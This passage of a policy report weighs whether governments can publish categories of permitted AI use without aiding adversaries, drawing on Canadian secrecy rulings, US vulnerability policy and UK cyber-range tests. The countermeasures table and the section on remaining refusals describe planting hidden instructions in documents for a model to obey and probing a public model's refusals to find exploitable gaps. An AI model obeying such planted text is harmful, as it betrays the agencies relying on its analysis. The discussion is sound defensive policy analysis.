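| Burn down a shop | Refuses | 22% | 36% |
| Burn down a shop | Obeys | 6% | 0% |
| Kill someone | Refuses | 35% | 36% |
| Kill someone | Obeys | 0.7% | 0% |

For the last two rows, the gang is already 95% sure that the state would never authorise a killing, and the other figures are unchanged. The list hardly affects the result. It matters much more for arson, where the gang had been unsure of the rule, because refusal becomes more suspicious and obedience clears the recruit completely. (The zeros assume that informants never break the rules, even to save their lives.)

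The government's argument is therefore weakest for murder, rape and torture, which gangs already expect the state to forbid. It is stronger for the less extreme crimes on Canada's list. A gang can order a beating far more readily than a murder, and it can read in the list that the intelligence service may not authorise bodily harm. Parliament could have forbidden only the worst crimes, which would have reassured the public while telling gangs very little they didn't already know.

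Leaving the limits vague also meant that the public could not tell whether officials could authorise an informant to join a punishment shooting. The Home Office had suggested that the state might not be responsible under human-rights law for a crime that would have happened anyway, and Reprieve and other groups warned that this reasoning would allow such an authorisation. The committee noted that a victim would be very unlikely to learn that officials had authorised the crime.

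In December 2020 a member of the House of Lords proposed adding Canada's wording to the bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Bill Debate* (2020). The bill became law in March 2021 without a list of forbidden crimes. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the oversight body, reviews authorisations in secret. Britain therefore chose cleared oversight without public categories, the arrangement recommended for AI in the seventh step of the mosaic objection.

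### When a list allows a countermeasure

The prisoner can use a list to rehearse for interrogation, and the gang can use one to set a test for informants. Publishing a list does this kind of damage only if it changes how an adversary behaves.

This can be put as a simple rule. Suppose that a countermeasure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *B* if the state really is doing what its adversary suspects. An adversary who gives that suspicion a probability *p* should adopt the countermeasure when

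*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*

A published entry changes the decision only if it moves *p* from one side of *C*/*B* to the other. In the earlier example about offensive cyber work, the label raised an adversary's belief from 95% to 99.7%. That would change the adversary's decision only on defences that cost between 95% and 99.7% of the loss they prevent. Cheaper defences were already worth buying. The entry on messages for foreign audiences raised belief from 20% to 82%, so it would make a much wider range of countermeasures worthwhile.

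The adversary also has to know where to apply the countermeasure. A gang knows which recruit it wants to test, and a prisoner knows who is questioning him, but someone who reads "offensive cyber assistance" on a list can't tell from that entry which network to defend. The table applies the rule to five possible entries on an AI list. Its judgements are estimates, since no government has published such a list and watched how its adversaries responded.

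| Entry | Possible countermeasure | What the entry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of intercepted messages | Encrypt messages, use code words | Almost nothing, because anyone who fears interception does this already |
| Intelligence analysis | Plant false documents, or hide instructions to the model in ordinary text | Confirmation that a model reads the material |
| Offensive cyber assistance | Repair software, isolate important networks | Very little, because the entry doesn't identify a network |
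| Targeting support | Build decoys and camouflage that fool image recognition | A reason to start, but no details of the sensors or the model |
| Foreign influence work | Investigate suspicious accounts, warn the public | Possibly a lot, if nobody suspected the state of doing this |

Translation is the easiest case. Encryption protects a message from a human linguist as well as from a model, so an adversary has no reason to wait for an official list before encrypting. Naming the language would be dangerous, though. If a small armed group that relied on a rare dialect learned that a model could now translate it, it would have good reason to change how it communicated.

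Intelligence analysis is a harder case, because the countermeasure works specifically against AI. A model might obey a line in a captured document telling the reader to ignore everything else in the file, whereas a human analyst would dismiss it. The objector can fairly say that an official entry encourages adversaries to try this. But adding a sentence to a document takes almost no effort, so *C*/*B* is tiny and a competent adversary would do it on a slight suspicion. If an agency's security depends on adversaries not having thought of this, it has a problem whether or not it publishes the entry.

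In targeting support, an adversary can take general precautions, such as hiding vehicles under nets, without knowing who or what is looking for them. To design a decoy that fools a particular model, the adversary would need to know which sensors the model uses and what confidence threshold it must meet before it recommends a strike. Category disclosure withholds both details.

Foreign influence work is the listed use most like an informant's work, because the model may talk directly to the people it is used to deceive, and they can test it. If members of an online group learn that a government uses AI to write to foreigners, they may start asking suspicious accounts questions that a person would answer and a model would not. The entry doesn't identify the government's accounts, but testing every suspicious one may take little effort.

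### What the system still refuses

Such a test needs something the model won't do, so a list of remaining refusals could be more useful to an adversary than a list of permissions. Suppose a government announced that its influence model never writes insults about religious groups. Members of the online group could demand such an insult from every newcomer, much as ministers feared gangs would demand a crime that informants were forbidden to commit.

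Refusals could also help people who never use the model. If an intelligence service's model declines to process instructions for making a pathogen, a smuggler might paste such instructions into every message, hoping the model will skip the rest. If a cyber model will not access hospital systems, an adversary might run its military servers from a hospital's network. That would endanger patients, and it would break the laws of war if it shielded a military target, but some adversaries would do it anyway.

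An adversary can infer the refusals from the gaps in a complete list of permissions, so leaving them off the list doesn't entirely solve the problem. Officials may use only the techniques in the interrogation manual, so a prisoner can work out that any other threat is a bluff.

The adversary has an additional advantage with AI because it can practise on the public model, whereas a gang has no public version of an informant to experiment on. It can try thousands of messages until it finds some that the model refuses to read, then check whether the government's list includes a category that would remove the refusal. If "chemical and biological defence" is missing from a complete list, the smuggler has some reason to think the pathogen trick will also work on the state version.

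Governments could reduce the risk by publishing broad permissions and a few absolute prohibitions that everyone expects, while giving cleared overseers the full list of refusals. They can also compensate for a model's weaknesses in ways they can't for an informant's. If a model refuses to translate a document, the agency can send it to a human translator without the smuggler knowing, but an informant whom a gang orders to burn down a shop has to respond himself, on the spot.

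## Canada's courts and the Arar report

When the Canadian government wants to keep sensitive information out of a legal proceeding or a public inquiry, a judge has to decide whether disclosing it would do more harm than good. British ministers never had to make that case to a judge about a list of forbidden crimes. In 2007 the Federal Court weighed the harm and benefit of disclosing about 1,500 words of an official report on Maher Arar. The government relied partly on the "mosaic effect", the Canadian name for the mosaic theory.

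American officials arrested Arar, a Canadian citizen born in Syria, on September 26, 2002, as he changed planes in New York. They held him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his captors tortured him and kept him in prison for nearly a year. No country ever charged him with a crime. Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), had shared information from its investigation with the Americans and had sent questions for the FBI to ask him.

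In February 2004 the government appointed a senior judge, Dennis O'Connor, to investigate what Canadian officials had done. O'Connor heard secret evidence behind closed doors and wrote two reports, one confidential and one public. He and the government settled most of their disputes over secrecy, and about 99.5% of the public report came out in September 2006. The government replaced each remaining passage, whether a word or a whole paragraph, with three asterisks, so its length did not give readers the clue Klein warned of. It then asked the Federal Court to keep those passages secret.

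### The three steps of section 38

The test is in section 38.06 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Evidence Act* (2013). Judges apply it in three steps set out in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Ribic v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2003), a case about a man on trial over a hostage-taking in Bosnia.

1. Whoever wants to disclose the information must show that it is relevant to the proceeding. This is easy to do.
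2. The Attorney General must show that disclosure would injure international relations, national defence or national security. If not, the judge can release the information.
3. If disclosure would cause injury, the judge decides whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. The side that wants disclosure has to make that case.

Judges give the government some deference at the second step. In the Federal Court's *Attorney General of Canada v. Commission of Inquiry* (2007), Justice Simon Noël wrote that judges should accept the Attorney General's view of the harm if it is reasonable, but that view must rest on facts the government has proved with evidence. Noël also pointed out that the Act refers to disclosure that "would" be injurious, not "could" be. The harm therefore has to be probable, whereas an American agency usually needs only a plausible prediction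 of harm.

For the third step, Noël listed factors to weigh, including how serious the injury would be, whether the public already knew the information, whether readers needed it to understand the inquiry's recommendations, and whether human rights were at stake. A judge who favours disclosure can release all of the information, part of it or a summary, and can attach conditions. An American judge who upholds a claim under Exemption 1 or 3 does not go on to weigh such factors.

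### What proof a mosaic claim needs

Two officials set out the mosaic claim in sworn statements. Geoffrey O'Brian, speaking for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), argued that an "informed reader" could combine the passages with other facts and work out whom CSIS was investigating and how much it knew. He said some people might also learn that CSIS had missed them. An RCMP official, whose name the court withheld, added that the fewer people had received a piece of information, the more an informed reader could learn from it about targets, sources and methods.

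The phrase "informed reader" comes from a 1989 Canadian ruling. It means someone who understands security matters and belongs to or has links with a group that poses a threat. Such a person knows the group's operations in detail, perhaps better than the security service does, so they may see the importance of a fact that looks harmless to others.

Noël took the danger seriously but held that "simply alleging" a mosaic effect was not enough. The government had to provide some evidence, based on the particular file, that disclosure would do harm.

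In this he followed Justice Richard Mosley, who had ruled in May 2007 on secret material in the prosecution of Mohammad Momin Khawaja, a Canadian facing terrorism charges. Mosley acknowledged that a judge has difficulty reading a document as an informed reader would, which American courts have treated as a reason to defer to the government. But Mosley concluded that the mosaic effect alone would usually not justify withholding a fact that looked innocuous, and that the government had to explain what made the fact dangerous.

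His ruling also shows why it helps to ask about particular facts. The government had blacked out "CSIS" in a table of the agencies and databases that investigators had checked. Mosley thought anyone would expect to find CSIS there, and the government's witnesses could not satisfactorily explain how confirming it would injure national security.

### What the blacked-out passages contained

Noël wrote a secret judgment explaining his decisions on the individual passages. The Federal Court published an edited version two years later as *Attorney General of Canada v. Commission of Inquiry* (2009). The table summarises his rulings.

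| Subject of the passages | Would disclosure cause injury? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RCMP warrant applications that used a confession from a Syrian prison | No | Released |
| The CIA's and FBI's interest in the RCMP investigation | No | Released |
| The CIA's and FBI's opinions of Arar, and what the CIA asked for | Yes | Mostly withheld |
| What CSIS knew about Arar and its assessment of him | Yes | Withheld |
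| CSIS's interest in two other men, Abdullah Almalki and Ahmad El-Maati | Yes | Withheld |
| An RCMP request for more information from Syria | No | Released |
| Syria's opinion of Arar | Yes | Released |
| CSIS officials' comments on American transfers of prisoners | No | Released |

The passages about warrants concerned a confession that El-Maati had made while Syrian military intelligence held him. In August 2002 he told a Canadian consular officer that his captors had tortured him into making it and that it was false. In September the RCMP relied on the confession when it applied for permission to intercept telephone calls. It told the judge that the information was accurate and did not mention Syria's record of torture or the possibility that El-Maati's captors had tortured him.

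The government objected that readers would be misled unless they also saw secret evidence against El-Maati. Noël answered that the passages were about how the police had obtained a warrant, not about whether El-Maati was dangerous.

Another released passage quoted Jack Hooper, then second-in-command at CSIS. He wrote in October 2002 that the Americans would like to get Arar to Jordan, where "they can have their way with him". O'Brian had sworn that disclosing the comment could damage relations with the United States. But the American practice of sending prisoners to other countries for questioning was already well known, and Noël wrote that security laws do not exist to protect officials from embarrassment.

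The balance of interests changed the result for only one of the eight subjects, which was Syrian officials' statement to Canada that Arar was not a major case and was "more of a nuisance". Noël accepted that revealing a confidential exchange with Syria would be injurious in principle, but thought the public interest in a case of torture was stronger. He released the other passages because he found no injury, and wherever else he found injury, he held that the balance favoured secrecy.

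Requiring evidence at the second step therefore led to the disclosure of more of the report than the balancing did. American judges could require similar evidence under Exemption 1 without waiting for Congress to add a public-interest test.

### Where the secrecy claims succeeded

Noël accepted the mosaic claim for CSIS's information about Arar. He thought the separate items might look insignificant to a casual reader but could show an informed one how much or how little CSIS knew. He gave examples, but they are blacked out in the published judgment, so the public can't check how good the evidence was. He allowed the report to say that CSIS had been interested in Arar, because the report's three volumes already mentioned CSIS 1,470 times. Disclosing that interest while withholding the details is close to the division proposed under category disclosure.

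The issue in Almalki's case was what official confirmation would add to his suspicion. CSIS had interviewed him many times, so he had reason to think it was investigating him. Noël replied that CSIS also interviews people merely because they may have information, and that there was "a world of difference" between a presumption and a confirmed fact. The size of that difference depends on how sure Almalki already was, which Noël did not estimate.

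The government also argued, orally and at the last minute, that releasing all the passages about the CIA and FBI at once would be injurious. Noël answered that if the passages were harmless individually, they should be harmless together. This is not true in general, as the earlier example of two coin tosses shows.

His other reason was much better. The report already mentioned the FBI 354 times and the CIA 24 times. The government had also earlier released an RCMP briefing note showing that both agencies had asked for help in bringing charges against Arar, and neither had complained about the release. The new passages could therefore add little to any mosaic about whether the agencies worked together.

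Noël was more lenient with claims based on the third-party rule, under which an agency that receives secret information from a foreign partner promises not to disclose it without permission. He withheld the CIA's and FBI's opinions of Arar mainly because of this rule, since Canada depends on its allies for intelligence. The feared harm was that those allies would share less, not that an adversary would piece information together. Yet he admitted that "maybe nothing will come of it", which is hard to reconcile with his requirement that harm be probable.

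### Whether a judge can see the whole picture

Intelligence officials can object that a judge sees only one file, while they know what adversaries have collected and what other agencies have disclosed. Noël agreed that officials have more knowledge and expertise, so he deferred to their predictions when those were reasonable. But he also informed himself by reading O'Connor's confidential report as well as the disputed text, and by questioning witnesses from both sides behind closed doors.

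The commission's lawyers, who had seen all the evidence, attended those closed hearings and could argue against the government. Arar and his own lawyers could not attend. The commission also had an expert, Reid Morden, a former head of CSIS who did not always agree with the government about the harm disclosure would cause. The judge still could not learn everything an adversary knew, but he could ask people who might know and hear an informed reply to their answers.

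Noël noted that, unlike O'Connor's commission, the side seeking disclosure in a section 38 case usually can't see the secret material. A lone defendant or journalist might have done worse than the commission.

The balancing also worked against the commission in one respect. O'Connor had written that the public report omitted no essential details, and Noël repeatedly counted this against releasing more. A government that published AI categories could likewise cite what it had published as a reason to withhold details. A government that briefed only cleared overseers could say the overseers were satisfied and refuse to publish even the categories.

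### The test since 2007

The Government of Canada's *Canada Evidence Act* (2003), the version Noël applied, allowed judges to release "information". Parliament changed this to "information or facts" in 2013 but kept the balancing test. A 2024 law against foreign interference added a general scheme for sensitive information in court challenges to federal administrative decisions, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Charter Statement*. The scheme took effect on August 19, 2024, as the Foreign Interference Commission records. It did not change section 38.06, which still had the same text in June 2026.

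The courts also continued to use the three steps, including in the Federal Court's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Almalki et al* (2010), which arose when Almalki and others sued the government. The government again relied on the mosaic effect in the Federal Court's *Khadr v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), where a man facing extradition to the United States had asked for information to help his defence.

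Canadian judges must weigh the public interest, but their orders to disclose aren't always final. Reforms in 2001 let the Attorney General personally issue a certificate that blocks disclosure after a court has ordered it, according to a parliamentary record on openparliament.ca.

Under section 24 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials can withhold information when necessary to safeguard national security, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 23 requires neither this balancing nor proof of harm. It covers information that comes from or relates to MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and certain other security bodies. If someone asked the Ministry of Defence for a list of what its AI model may do, officials relying on section 24 would have to weigh the public interest. If GCHQ had supplied an identical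 list, they could refuse to release it under section 23 without doing so.

### The three steps applied to an AI list

Section 38 applies to legal proceedings and inquiries, not to ordinary requests for Canadian government records, which fall under a different statute. So suppose a commission is investigating why an agency detained the wrong man after an AI model flagged him, and it wants to publish the five entries in the invented list near the start of this report.

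The first step might shorten the list. "Intelligence analysis" is clearly relevant to the man's detention, but "chemical and biological defence" probably isn't, unless the government has told the commission to examine everything the agency does with AI.

At the second step, the Attorney General would have to show probable harm from each relevant entry. For "offensive cyber assistance", the government would need evidence of what an adversary could learn by combining the entry with contract notices and job advertisements. The mere possibility of combining them would not be enough. If the adversary already assumed the work was being done, such evidence would be difficult to provide, and the judge could treat the entry like the well-known contacts between the RCMP and the FBI.

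The Attorney General could answer with Noël's distinction between suspicion and confirmation. That distinction was persuasive in Almalki's case partly because the confirmation would have been about him, and he could have changed his behaviour, but no one could learn from the cyber entry which network to defend. The entry on messages for foreign audiences is more dangerous to publish, since an adversary is less likely to expect it. If officials could also show that readers would start testing suspicious accounts, a judge would probably find injury. If an ally had told Canada in confidence what the ally's own model was allowed to do, the third-party rule would probably keep that information secret without any mosaic argument.

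Only the entry on foreign messages would then reach the third step. If the model had flagged the man because he replied to one of the government's false accounts, the public would need the entry to understand his detention, and the judge might release it despite the harm. If the entry had no connection with his case, the judge would probably keep it secret.

The judge could also order a vaguer summary, though Noël considered summaries for the passages he withheld and thought none appropriate. The government had offered to let O'Connor say that he had seen the Americans' analysis of Arar's computer and their assessment of how he behaved in interviews, but not what either contained. The commission argued that this would be unfair to Arar, because readers would learn that the evidence existed but not how questionable it was. An entry reading "intelligence analysis" has a similar weakness, because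 the public would learn from it that a model may have examined the detained man's file, but not how often the model flags the wrong person.

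## Offensive cyber: secret policy, published rules and public capability tests

Under the Canadian test, a government would have to prove what an adversary could learn from the entry "offensive cyber assistance" before withholding it. Opponents of disclosure readily cite this category because a target that expects an attack can repair its software. But an adversary would read any new entry alongside what is already public. The United States and Britain have published rules for their own hacking, and a British government institute publishes how well AI models can hack.

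### The American policy on software flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that finds one can report it, which protects everyone who uses the program, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's systems. Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

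Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how the 2010 version worked. The agency that found a flaw sent a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which had one business day to alert the other agencies. Those agencies had five days to say whether keeping or reporting the flaw would affect their operations. If they disagreed, a review board voted. If the decision was to report the flaw, the agency had seven business days to do so. If the decision was to keep it, the board reconsidered every year. Flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding, were exempt from review.

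Officials kept the existence of the process secret until 2014, when researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. ODNI denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

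ODNI did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, later said that the NSA had reviewed its own finds internally but that the government-wide process was not working. The board was supposed to write an annual report, but no rule required it to send one to Congress. Publishing the policy would have given legislators and reporters a reason to ask for the report, though it would not by itself have exposed the failure.

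### What the lawsuit released

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested the policy under FOIA in May 2014 and sued in July. The government first claimed that the whole document was classified. According to EFF, the government dropped that claim in 2015, a few weeks before EFF was due to challenge it in court, and released a redacted version.

The blacked-out words included every reference to "offensive" use of software flaws. Officials swore that even acknowledging such use could cause "serious damage to the national security". EFF replied with a brief that collected the government's own public statements, and in January 2016 the government restored the references. According to EFF, the new text confirmed that agencies might want a flaw for offensive, defensive or law-enforcement purposes.

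Including "offensive cyber assistance" on an AI list would disclose that the government does this kind of work, without identifying a target or tool. The officials' sworn prediction was about nearly the same fact. They abandoned that prediction within weeks, which is good evidence that agencies sometimes overstate the consequences of disclosing a label. It is weaker evidence about labels that would surprise people, because almost everyone already believed that the NSA hacked foreign networks.

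EFF lost its challenge to the remaining redactions, which included the names of the participating agencies. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. National Security Agency et al*, Seeborg (2016) read the complete document in private and found that the hidden passages did not match anything the government had officially disclosed. He saw no sign of bad faith in the earlier, broader redactions and thought courts should not penalise an agency for reconsidering them.

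Twenty months later the White House published a revised charter anyway. By then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked a collection of the NSA's hacking tools, and Dark Reading (2017) linked the leak to later demands for openness. The Washington Times (2017) reported that attackers had used leaked American tools against victims in the United States and abroad. The charter named the agencies on the board and listed the factors they weigh. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted the White House official presenting the charter as saying that the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through the process.

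| Date | What the government released | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The existence of the process and its stated preference for reporting flaws | The policy itself |
| 2015 | The policy, with redactions | Every mention of offensive use |
| January 2016 | Offensive and law-enforcement purposes, the general procedure | The participating agencies, some other passages |
| November 2017 | A revised charter, with the agencies and the factors they weigh | Individual decisions, votes, the number of flaws kept |
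| Report for fiscal 2023 | The number of flaws reported for repair | The number reviewed, kept or exempted |

Civil-liberties groups used the 2016 release to object that only government agencies took part in decisions and that nobody independent supervised them. The 2017 charter put the National Security Council in charge and gave priority to the public's interest unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The leak may have done more than the critics to bring about these changes, but the critics could hardly have objected to the board's membership without reading how the board worked.

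### Two numbers that combine

Congress later required ODNI to send the intelligence committees a classified report each year, with a public appendix. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government reported 39 flaws to software makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered. The law also calls for the number of reported flaws that the makers repaired, but ODNI said the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

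The count gives a rare chance to watch a small mosaic form, because officials had previously said that they report more than 90% of the flaws they review. Suppose that they reported exactly 90% of the new flaws in 2023. The number they kept is then

29 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.9 ≈ 3.2

This estimate requires both published numbers, and the government has never released the true figure. The ten reconsidered cases also show that it had been holding at least ten flaws from previous years.

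The estimate is rough, though. If the rate were 95% instead of 90%, Washington would have kept about one and a half new flaws instead of about three. The 90% figure is also older than the count, and neither includes flaws exempt from review. Even a precise total would be of little use to a foreign engineer, because it would not show which programs to repair. A list of the affected products would be far more dangerous.

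Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate intelligence committee and published the appendix, wants more disclosure. When Zetter Zero Day asked whether the classified reports let the committees oversee the process properly, his office said they did not. This is one office's opinion, but Wyden is a cleared overseer, and the seventh step of the mosaic objection assumes that cleared overseers get what they need in confidence.

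### Britain's account of its hackers

Britain described the work itself in more detail. The National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, brings together staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and MI6 to carry out offensive operations. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) sets out three principles for these operations: they should be accountable, meaning legal and ethical; precise in timing and target; and calibrated, with officers assessing the likely impact, including any risk of escalation. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the document the most detailed explanation of British offensive cyber capability up to that time.

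The force sorts its operations into three broad categories:

- countering terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm
- countering threats to data and to the systems people rely on
- supporting military operations and foreign policy

These are categories of purpose, so they are vaguer than the entries proposed for an AI list. But the force describes its techniques elsewhere in the paper. It may make an adversary's technology work badly or stop working, or block communications at a critical moment. It also contacts hostile actors directly online and covertly exposes information about them to "a range of audiences". An entry on foreign influence work would therefore be less surprising from Britain than from a state that had published nothing, though it would still reveal that a model writes some of the messages.

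The force will not generally confirm individual operations, because it says confirmation would remove a useful ambiguity and might help adversaries build better defences. It also keeps most of its doctrine secret. The force, which runs the operations itself, draws the line between secret and public information close to where advocates of category disclosure want it.

Publication may even help the force's operations. The force often prefers to make a system unreliable over time, because an adversary can quickly replace one that stops working. An adversary who has read this may begin to distrust its own equipment whenever something goes wrong, but it may also investigate faults more carefully, which would help it find real intrusions. The force evidently judged publication worth the risk, partly because it thinks it needs public consent, which it calls a "licence to operate".

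Lonergan, a researcher quoted in *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’* by RUSI, a London defence institute, thought the National Cyber Force's paper explained the value of cyber operations more clearly than current American strategy documents did. The force has since continued the public discussion by funding a research network on offensive cyber operations run by RUSI, which published a collection of essays in July 2026. RUSI states the funding in the collection.

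### What public tests already measure

None of these documents covers how good AI models are at hacking, but that is the easiest thing for an adversary to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

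AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of GCHQ, helped review its design.

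On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Each model started on a computer connected to the range's network but without a password for it, and had to obtain the credential that controls the Windows machines in the research section. The models worked out how to do this by designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

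| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time under the same conditions would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, as this one did, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05.

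*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats about the test conditions. No person or AI system responded to the intrusions. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the institute noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human directing the model could improve the results.

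The test is especially relevant to the mosaic objection because the institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so it tested a model that would attempt work the public version often refuses. That is closer to a state AI configuration than to anything an ordinary customer can use. A foreign intelligence service can therefore learn from a British government publication roughly what such a configuration could do to a network of known design, how long it would take and what it would cost, none of which appears in an entry reading "offensive cyber assistance".

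Other public results support this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top "Elite" tier. OpenAI has published the definition of its "Critical" cyber threshold, which a model meets if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had earlier announced that it could not rule out Astra having reached this threshold, and AISI's latest results support that rating for both Astra models. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so a rival has little need to deduce whether the British government thinks AI can hack.

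These tests don't show how a model performs against a defended military network, or when an agency gives it classified intelligence about a target, its own stock of zero-day flaws and a skilled team. Publishing the category label wouldn't disclose those things either. If an agency's real capability is much greater than the public results suggest, publishing the label would reveal no more about the difference than publishing nothing.

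The American government has become warier of publishing test results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that in June the administration reportedly told its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop issuing public reports on models. The White House also decided to keep secret its framework for reviewing powerful models before release. De Mooy argues that the government should publish which kinds of capability trigger a review but classify the tests. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with thresholds for things like encryption strength made public and the methods of assessment kept secret.

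The comparison with export rules only partly supports category disclosure. Companies need to know an export threshold to obey it, but nobody outside government has to obey a list of what an agency's model may do. Still, the export rules show that officials can describe a dangerous capability in general terms year after year while keeping the details classified.

### Permissions that OpenAI publishes

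Developers have also begun to publish the terms on which they relax cyber refusals for customers outside the secret agencies. OpenAI's models refused tasks such as stealing passwords, and automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, but these measures could also obstruct people whose job is to defend networks. OpenAI therefore invited security researchers to apply for access to more permissive models through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

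The problem has grown as refusals have become stricter. Fortune (2026), citing OpenAI's figures, reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The current version of the programme, Daybreak, has two levels of approval, Blue and Red. Customers with Blue approval get the standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI reduces refusals on those models only for customers who have Red approval and switch Daybreak on for the request. Approval doesn't remove every safeguard or let customers resell their access or touch systems they have no authority to test.

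OpenAI has also named the kinds of work. One version of its help page for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, listed red teaming (simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences) and penetration testing as workflows that "require offensive cyber capabilities". Another version listed red teaming, exploit development, malware analysis and reverse engineering. A reader who compares the two pages can't tell whether OpenAI changed the permissions or just chose different examples.

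OpenAI also has a government branch, Government Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes refusals for government customers. Its published terms restrict access to approved users doing "lawful, authorized defensive cybersecurity work" for an approved government mission, government systems or infrastructure that a government has validated for protection.

Defence and attack overlap technically. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may ask the model to write a working exploit and try it on a copy of the system. The same exploit would work on someone else's network. The two uses differ in whether they are permitted, which a list for state configurations would disclose.

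### What the label would still confirm

The public record makes it hard to argue that publishing the phrase "offensive cyber assistance" would reveal a secret skill. In the earlier Bayesian example, the adversary was already 95% sure the work existed. After the December results, a competent intelligence service would probably be at least that sure that a major power's agencies want a model with that skill.

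The objection is stronger when a published list shows which agency uses offensive cyber assistance, because that could reveal the agency's supplier. Suppose that four companies supply models to a country's agencies, each is equally likely to supply a particular agency, and three of them publish terms that forbid offensive work. If that agency then lists offensive cyber assistance, a reader might conclude that its supplier is the fourth company. An adversary would gain log₂ 4, or 2 bits, about eight times as much as from the label in the earlier example. This would be a real mosaic, since neither the list nor the terms name the supplier.

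If an adversary knew which company supplied the model, its engineers could test the public version for text or file names that confuse it, then place them on their own servers. Its spies could concentrate on that company's employees. If the model behaves in recognisable ways, investigators could compare traces of an intrusion with the public version's behaviour and be more confident about who was responsible. A configured model might behave differently enough from the public one to defeat these efforts, but a target would have good reason to try.

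The inference could fail because a company's classified contract may allow more than its public terms. OpenAI's government terms mention only defensive work, but they cover a single programme, and an adversary couldn't safely assume that no other agreement exists. If the agency's supplier is already public, the label reveals nothing new about their relationship, but it does confirm what the agency may ask the supplier's model to do.

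Officials could avoid most of the problem by publishing one list for the whole government. An entry would then show only that some agency may use AI for offensive work, which a rival already assumes. But the public couldn't tell which agency had the permission, and one that seems ordinary for a military cyber command would be alarming for a tax office. Dividing the list into a few large groups, such as defence, intelligence and civilian agencies, would show whether civilian agencies had the permission without linking it to a particular military unit and its contractor.

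The argument about suppliers is also specific enough for an overseer to check. Officials would have to show that the supplier is secret, that the other companies' terms rule them out, and that the proposed wording points to the only company left. If they can, the overseer should let them reword or withhold that entry. They would need separate reasons to reword or withhold any other entry.

### Diplomatic and escalation costs

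A foreign government may object to an official list even when its spies learn nothing from it. If it privately believes that a rival uses AI to hack, it can ignore the matter. Once the rival publishes the fact, everyone knows it at the same time, so the foreign government's legislators and newspapers may ask what it intends to do, and it may feel obliged to protest or announce a similar programme.

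In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns. With tension over AI hacking already high, an American or British list of what government AI may do in cyber operations would give Beijing an official text to quote when accusing either country of endangering everyone's networks.

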